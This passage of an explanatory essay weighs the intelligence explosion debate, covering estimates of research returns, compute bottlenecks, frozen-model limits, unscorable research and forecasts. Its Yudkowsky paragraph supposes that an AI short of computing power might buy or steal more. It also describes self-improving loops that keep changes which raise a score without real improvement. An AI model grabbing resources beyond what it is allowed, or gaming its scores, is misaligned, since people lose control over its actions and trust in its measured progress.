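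Cunningham and colleagues also estimate the returns from growth rates, but they count people and computing power together as research effort. They assume that both software efficiency and research effort tripled each year, which gives returns of 1, the boundary between a slowdown and an explosion. They list other published estimates of efficiency growth, ranging from 2.5-fold a year for the early stage of training large models to tenfold for the whole process of building a model. If research effort still tripled each year, those figures would imply returns of 0.8 and 2.1. Whether the model predicts a slowdown or an explosion can therefore depend on the choice of efficiency measure alone.

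The number of published authors is also a rough measure of labour. If software improves by a steady 30% a year while the number of authors in the field grows by 20%, the estimate of r is 1.5. But if researchers in neighbouring fields contributed to the progress, and the whole group grew by 30% a year, the true r is 1.

Chan and colleagues list more reasons why r could be lower or higher than estimated. The computing power used for training grew rapidly during the period the data cover, and some methods, such as the transformer architecture behind today's language models, help much more in large models than in small ones. Some of the apparent improvement in software may therefore be due to more computing power, which would make the estimates too high. But most of the estimates leave out improvements made after the main training, including better scaffolds, and could be too low for that reason.

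Economists have tested models of this kind mainly on fields that grow by a few percent a year, so applying them to millions of AI researchers is a large extrapolation. The estimates make it plausible that r is above 1, but they don't establish it.

### While people still do part of the research

The growth model starts once AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask when the loop would start to accelerate by itself with people still involved, and they measure AI's ability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In past data, 1% more training compute raised a model's score by about 0.065 points, and they assume that making training methods 1% more efficient does the same. With returns of 1, 1% more research effort makes training 1% more efficient. So the loop accelerates by itself only if a gain of 0.065 points raises research effort by more than 1%, or about 15% per point.

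Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Even if AI made researchers four times as productive over that period, as Anthropic's staff survey suggests, their productivity rose only 9% with each point. A 15% rise with each point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

By this rough calculation, the loop isn't self-sustaining yet. Progress at a company can still speed up, as METR found at Anthropic, because the company is adding staff and computing power and because AI can help research without setting off a chain of further gains. The survey figure is probably too high, but an average over the whole period may understate the effect of the newest models. Cunningham and colleagues think each additional point now adds more to research than it used to, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

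### Which self-modifications the argument needs

In the growth model, editing the scaffold around a frozen model raises A if the same chips then do more useful work, as when AIDE² shortened its agents' prompts. Better training methods can also raise A by producing a more capable model with the same computing power.

Scaffold edits alone are unlikely to keep r above 1 for long. Cunningham and colleagues describe how AI could cause a temporary "growth spurt" by improving only one part of a process, until the other parts limit further progress. For example, if AI speeds up only the coding in a research project, the rest of the work limits how fast the project can go. Some parts also have limited room for improvement. A GPU kernel that runs at half its maximum efficiency can become at most twice as efficient.

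A frozen model probably creates a similar limit. Its scaffold can remove wasted calls and correct avoidable mistakes, but each improvement leaves fewer to find. The leading models in the MetaRSI-v1 experiment gained less each time they improved their scaffolds, though the benchmark also had fewer unsolved tasks left.

The argument therefore depends on AI improving the methods and data used to train new models, and so changing the weights. Scaffold edits can help by making today's models better researchers, which is the purpose of AIDE². But a Darwin Gödel Machine that edits only its own Python files lacks most of this feedback loop. The published estimates of r are weak evidence about such a system, because they measure training efficiency and mostly leave out scaffolds.

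### More copies or better AI

The growth model treats all progress as if it added researchers. This makes sense when software gets cheaper to run, because a company can then run more copies, but it makes less sense when better training produces a more capable model. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to such gains, and call this assumption "potentially questionable".

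For this reason, Ord calls the process in the model an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion". He considers it something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent and would presumably do so whenever that brought faster progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) sets a stricter condition, giving efficiency and capability separate returns and requiring both to be above 1 for an explosion. If the returns were 1.5 for efficiency and 0.8 for capability, growth would slow down because the lower return determines the outcome.

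Part of the disagreement is about whether many copies can replace a better researcher. Cunningham and colleagues cite older estimates which imply that a one-point gain on the capability index is equivalent to having 16% to 35% more copies. At that rate, the 16-point gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8 would be equivalent to having between 11 and 120 times as many copies. But as Chan and colleagues note, for some problems even an enormous number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius.

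The second premise allows for either better AI or more copies of the same AI, but reaching superintelligence requires better AI at some point. A million copies of a good researcher could produce a great deal of research without any copy becoming more able. The copies might discover how to build something far more intelligent, but the growth model doesn't show that they would.

### From faster progress to superintelligence

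Even if r starts above 1, it must eventually fall below 1, because computation has physical limits. The fourth premise is that AI reaches superintelligence before this happens. Nobody knows how much room for improvement is left, or how much improvement superintelligence would take. The example's thousandfold rise in A doesn't correspond to any particular level of ability.

Acceleration could also be limited to certain kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter for the wider economy. The loop needs only the narrow ones, so AI might get better and better at programming and mathematics, where it can check its results quickly, while improving slowly at work where feedback is scarce. Such an AI would not count as superintelligent. However, an AI that was only trying to raise its benchmark scores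 might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, which would help it in many other fields.

Yudkowsky argues that an AI can be expected to get past some of the obstacles outside the self-improvement loop because it can act against them. Uranium in a reactor can't push out a control rod that an operator has inserted, but an intelligent agent that runs short of computing power may look for a method that needs less, or buy or steal more. Its response would depend on its goals and abilities, and on how well people protect their computers.

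## The case against an intelligence explosion, and the replies

Most critics of the intelligence explosion accept that AI can speed up AI research but doubt that the speed-up would compound for long enough to reach superintelligence. Their most developed objection is that research needs computing power as well as researchers.

### Compute and experiments

Researchers usually can't tell whether an idea for a better model will work until they train a model with it, and large tests use thousands of chips. If a company suddenly had millions of AI systems doing research, they would have to share the chips it already owned. The simple growth model behind the case for an explosion includes the number of researchers but not the supply of chips.

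Economists describe such limits with a production function:

F = (αL^ρ + (1 − α)K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

F is the effective research effort, L is research labour and K is the computing power available for experiments. The weight α is labour's share, and ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. Suppose α is 0.5 and L and K are both 1 today, so F is 1 too. If ρ is negative and K stays at 1, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, and F can never exceed 0.5^(1/ρ). This ceiling is 2 when ρ is −1 and 32 when ρ is −0.2.

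The table shows how much faster research would go with more labour and the same computing power. When ρ is 0, the formula becomes F = L^0.5 × K^0.5, which has no ceiling.

| ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | No ceiling |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

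At 32 times today's pace, a year's progress would take 11 days. But ideas get harder to find, so progress slows once research effort stops growing. A negative ρ therefore allows a burst of fast progress but not endless acceleration.

Nobody has a good measurement of ρ for AI research. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) responds to an Epoch AI post that used an estimate from American manufacturing, equivalent to a ρ of about −0.4. At that value, unlimited AI researchers would speed up progress only about sixfold. Other economic estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies maximum speedups of about 2 to 100 times.

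The ceiling also depends on α, the weight on labour. Ho and Whitfill estimate in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that AI labs spend about two-thirds of their research money on compute. If α is set to one-third on that basis, instead of one-half, the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 drops from 32 to 7.6.

Compute matters even when ρ is 0, because doubling labour alone then has less effect than doubling both labour and compute. The returns parameter r therefore has to be multiplied by labour's share. If that share is one-third, Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r fall from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6, well below the 1 needed for acceleration.

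### Two answers from the same data

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how easily compute and researchers can replace each other at AI companies, measured by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes. If it is below 1, they are complements, and there is a limit to what more labour can achieve without more compute. They collected estimates of pay, staff numbers, compute and compute prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering 27 company-years.

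In the first version of the model, σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, is 2.58. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over the period, and the companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose. This happens when the cheaper input can replace the other.

The second version replaces compute with the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models. Because those models kept growing, the price of such an experiment rose faster than researchers' pay. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that they couldn't use researchers instead. The estimate of σ in this version is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, and a σ of 0 would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra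 experiments.

So the answer depends on whether progress requires experiments near the size of the largest models, which Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know. For the second estimate, they had only one figure for the ratio of research compute to training compute, from a news report about OpenAI in 2024, and applied it to every company and year. This makes the number of large experiments constant in their data by assumption, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate is fragile too. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the dividing line, when they calculated compute prices differently.

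They also show that if σ were below 1, better software could cause an explosion only if ideas got easier to find as software improved. They find this implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI.

### Progress that came from larger models

Compute could also limit progress because some innovations help large models far more than small ones, so the gain appears only when someone trains a larger model. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI essay that gives its author's own views, describes an experiment comparing the transformer with an older design, the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with 10^15 calculations of training and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 calculations, about the scale of the largest models in the comparison, gives a total efficiency gain of more than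 20,000 times, most of it from the transformer and one other innovation that works better at scale.

If this is right, much of the progress that seems to come from a steady stream of discoveries came from building bigger models with a few good ideas, and the published estimates of r would be too high. But the experiment used at most 10^18 calculations, so the figure of 20,000 is extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. Better training data may also account for much of the progress, and it's unclear whether data improvements depend on scale in the same way.

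The essay also gives an argument for a higher r. Its author now thinks software efficiency improves about tenfold a year instead of threefold, though this is very uncertain. For a given growth in research effort, that would roughly double r and bring the highest of Ho and Whitfill's reduced estimates back above 1. On balance, the author considers an explosion less likely than before but doesn't rule it out.

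New ideas may also need large experiments. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a University of Chicago team's review, which found that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and confirm. Researchers could not have just found them in small models and scaled them up.

### How Forethought answers the compute objection

Forethought thinks ρ for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which would mean that compute limits progress only late in an explosion. One reason is that estimates from manufacturing come from cases where the ratio of workers to machines changed about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The formula has never been tested over such a range.

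The manufacturing estimates also measure the effect of having more workers, while AIs that do research could become smarter and faster. In a survey that Forethought cites, eight AI researchers estimated how much faster progress would be if everyone at an AI company were as good as its best employee. Their median answer was six times. With a ρ of −0.4, not even an unlimited number of researchers could achieve that. The survey is tiny and asked for guesses, but it shows that the manufacturing figure is far from what people in the field expect.

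Research depends on experiments, and the compute each experiment needs can also fall. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. Better researchers could design experiments more carefully, stop the hopeless ones early and learn more from small models.

A critic can answer that only experiments near the largest scale matter, and that these don't get cheaper because the largest models keep growing. Forethought replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of such experiments has fallen over the past ten years, yet progress hasn't slowed. This is a good argument if the progress came from new discoveries, but if much of it came from scaling up a few old ones, larger training runs could have kept the measured rate of progress high while discoveries became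 rarer.

Forethought also says that the choice between −0.2 and 0 makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But the formula already gives a threefold difference when labour has grown 1,000-fold. Labour would grow more than 1,000-fold if a company went from a few thousand researchers to the equivalent of 20 million, the estimate Chan and colleagues gave for OpenAI.

The two sides disagree less in their forecasts than in their arguments. Forethought gave a 10–40% chance that software alone could bring a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year. The Epoch AI essay gave about a 15% chance of a similar amount of software progress in a year.

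Anthropic's recent acceleration is the first large test of the objection, but it rules out only the extreme version, in which extra research labour is almost useless by itself. Davidson points out that the company's progress roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, which would be surprising if that version were true. A doubling is still compatible with a ceiling at several times today's pace, and even the bottom row of the table allows research to go up to twice as fast.

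*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* combines estimates of recent progress in a simulation, and an intelligence explosion occurs in 49% of runs. The largest source of uncertainty is how fast AI is getting cheaper to run. The model leaves out any shortage of compute for training or experiments, and including one would lower the 49%.

### The limits of a frozen model

Most self-modifying agents rewrite their scaffold, the code around a model, and leave the model itself unchanged. If a further improvement needs an insight that the model wouldn't produce in a million tries, no arrangement of prompts will produce it. The gains then end once the scaffold has the model performing as well as it can.

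That ceiling can be higher than it looks, because a model can write programs that do things it can't do by itself. The Gödel Agent's model failed at the Game of 24 until it wrote a search algorithm that solved every puzzle. But someone has to recognise that a search will work, and no such method is known for most open research questions.

A better reply is that a self-improving system doesn't have to keep the same model. The agent in RSI-Env retrained its own weights, and AI companies regularly replace the whole model. A frozen model can also contribute to its successors. Whitfill and Wu cite AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that found algorithms which cut the training time of language models by 1%. The saving is small in a field where efficiency improves several-fold a year, but later models benefit from it.

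This reply answers the objection for AI companies, but not for the Darwin Gödel Machine or its relatives. It also raises the compute problem again. An agent can rewrite a prompt in minutes and retrain a small model in hours, but training a new leading model can take months and enormous numbers of chips. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that progress would probably stop accelerating when developers could no longer shorten the time between generations.

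### Improving only what can be scored

A self-improving loop keeps the changes that raise a score, so it may discard improvements that the score doesn't measure and keep changes that raise the score without making the system better. This is a problem because some parts of AI research are hard to score well. A program can check in seconds whether code passes its tests, but researchers may not know whether a question was worth a year's work even after they have spent the year on it.

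Salvaggio argues that recent progress reflects this difference. Companies now train models with "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", in which a model tries problems whose answers can be checked and training reinforces whatever led to correct answers. This has made models much better at programming and mathematics. He argues that this doesn't show they have improved equally at the other things research requires.

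He describes a study from the summer of 2026 that tested this directly. The researchers took questions from unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference and had AI agents investigate them from scratch. The papers' authors then graded the results. The agents could do the engineering, but they stuck with approaches that had clearly failed and made little use of feedback.

Internal company data also suggest that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in everyday research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) looks at the length of tasks AI can complete with 80% reliability. The length extrapolated from benchmarks was 33 times the length in OpenAI's data on its own work and 41 times the length in Google's.

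Defenders of the explosion reply that AI research may be checkable enough for AI to become good at it. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most, based on its rapid progress in fields with verifiable answers. Mathematics is encouraging because proofs take creativity to find but a computer can check them. Similarly, a company can test whether a new training method lowers a model's error rate by training a model with it.

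The comparison with proofs is incomplete, because a proof is either correct or not, while a lower error rate may not make a model more useful. Checking a proof also takes little computing power compared with training a model. But a company doesn't need a perfect way to score every decision. A comment on Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, suggests rewarding models for research ideas that later improve performance in small experiments, and for correctly forecasting the results of training runs. Skills learned this way might carry over to work that is harder to check.

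Another option is a learned judge, a model trained or prompted to predict what human experts would say about a piece of work. It can score essays or research plans that have no automatic test. But a loop that tries thousands of versions will tend to find the ones the judge overrates. The best evolved paper reviewers among the hyperagents matched about 71% of conference decisions, which are themselves a rough guide to quality. A judge with that accuracy could help sort many drafts, but it's a weak basis for thousands of rounds of unsupervised improvement.

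ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, estimates how much a weak evaluator might matter. The model in this LessWrong post separates two kinds of research judgement. One is about whether a result from a small experiment will hold at a larger scale, which a company can check. The other is about whether the measured result has any real value, which is much harder to check. If AI improves at both equally quickly, the model predicts AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks in June 2027. If its judgement of real value improves at one-sixth of that rate, the date moves to February 2029. The one-sixth is an assumption, but the calculation shows that slow progress on unscorable work need not stop an explosion. It could delay one by 20 months, or by much longer if that judgement hardly improved at all.

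A related worry is that, for most fields outside programming, the data needed for superintelligence will come only from using AI throughout the economy, a claim ronbodkin cites from Tom Reed. For example, an AI can't learn what customers will buy just by thinking in a data centre. Forethought replies that AI could invent a way of learning from far fewer examples and then apply it to real tasks, some of which it could practise from the start. This would reduce the need for data, but an AI would still have to wait for some of it, such as the results of a clinical trial.

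### Programs too complex to understand

An agent that improves by adding code also has more code to understand. In 2015 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy discussed this as a possible limit on recursive self-improvement. If the agent's complexity grows faster than its ability to understand complex programs, its edits will get worse until they break as much as they fix. Yin and colleagues raised the same possibility for the Gödel Agent.

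The experiments give some support to both sides. AIDE²'s evolved agents were hard to interpret and contained code with no effect. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed modifier succeeded less often as the agents' files grew, while agents that modified themselves succeeded more often. For 80 rounds, the agents' ability to modify themselves seems to have improved fast enough to handle their growing code.

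An agent also doesn't need to understand all of itself. Programmers maintain systems with millions of lines of code, which no one person fully knows, by dividing them into parts and testing each one. An agent could do the same, or spend some rounds simplifying its code. Training can even improve a neural network by adjusting billions of numbers whose individual roles nobody can explain, as long as there is a reliable measure of improvement. Complexity is therefore less of an obstacle where tests are good enough to catch faults.

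### Intelligence outside the machine

In his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, objected to treating intelligence as a quantity inside a brain or computer that can simply be increased. He argued that people solve problems with their bodies and with tools, language and knowledge accumulated over thousands of years. A gifted child raised without those tools, language or knowledge would not invent physics. In his view, a machine with a better "brain" would still depend on the civilisation around it, and civilisation as a whole, rather than any individual, designs better tools and machines.

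Chollet added that civilisation already improves itself without an intelligence explosion. Science produces instruments and computers that help scientists, and the number of scientists has grown enormously, yet in his view the pace of important discoveries has stayed roughly steady. Each field gets harder as it matures, and researchers spend more time keeping up with one another.

Yudkowsky replied in the same year that differences between brains still matter a great deal. A chimpanzee raised in a human home shares much of a child's environment but doesn't learn mathematics. Chollet had also cited a theorem that no problem-solving method is better than all others across every possible problem. Yudkowsky answered that real-world problems are only a small and orderly selection of these, so one method can be better at nearly everything that matters.

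Today's AI also fits Chollet's picture better than an isolated machine would. Language models learn from much of what people have written, use people's tools, and can work in groups, so an AI company already provides the surroundings he thought intelligence needs. That leaves his observation about science, which is a claim about returns. If ideas get harder to find quickly enough, even a civilisation of AIs will improve at a steady or falling rate. The history of science doesn't settle this, because no past discovery could create millions of additional scientists within days.

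Salvaggio similarly questions the "self" that is supposed to improve. Many agents running at a company are copies of one model, so they tend to choose the same tasks and repeat the same mistakes. He compares such a closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until only noise remains. To keep improving, AI needs an outside source of variety and new information.

This objection holds for a model trained only on its own output, but experiments add information that no model wrote. If an agent expects a new training method to work and the resulting model is worse, the agent has learned something from outside itself. Variety is harder to ensure, although the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive offers one way, since it lets the search return to versions it had passed over and develop them. At an AI company, the "self" that improves includes the staff, their data and their computers.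 Progress in such a system could accelerate, but it would be misleading to say that the AI had done it alone.

### What forecasters expect

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, shortened its forecasts sharply after METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. This means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the team member who expected the fastest progress had given even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

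Lifland and colleagues use METR's estimates to calculate that AI is making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their previous forecast had put the chance of this happening by November 2026 below 4%. They then extrapolated several trends, including the share of research work that AI does and the speed-ups that staff report. The results range from early 2027 to mid-2028. Several of the methods use the same data from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The team couldn't establish why its earlier model had been so wrong.

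According to ronbodkin, the AI Futures model assumes that compute keeps growing by about 180% a year, so its forecast doesn't depend on software alone and the compute objection is less damaging to it.

Critics have mostly attacked the step from faster AI research to superintelligence. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR studied only AI research. METR's findings therefore give no reason to change your mind if you think AI will lack the data or feedback to master other fields.

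He also doubts that AI is helping Anthropic's researchers as much as some calculations require. In informal polls, staff reported working up to 12 times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's staff, which implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. But the question compared OpenAI's newest AI with GPT-5.2, an older model that was already useful, so the answer understates the benefit compared with having no AI. Davidson, who thinks the METR report makes an explosion more likely, is also less confident than the AI Futures Project and says it "could still go either way".

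Patel allows somewhat more time and expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, possibly as early as 2027.

Most recent forecasts of AI progress have turned out too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over 18 months and found that superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events, had underestimated progress more than AI experts had. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as things they expected in six months tended to happen within six to 18 months. An 18-month record is weak evidence of how quickly AI will master work whose results are hard to check.
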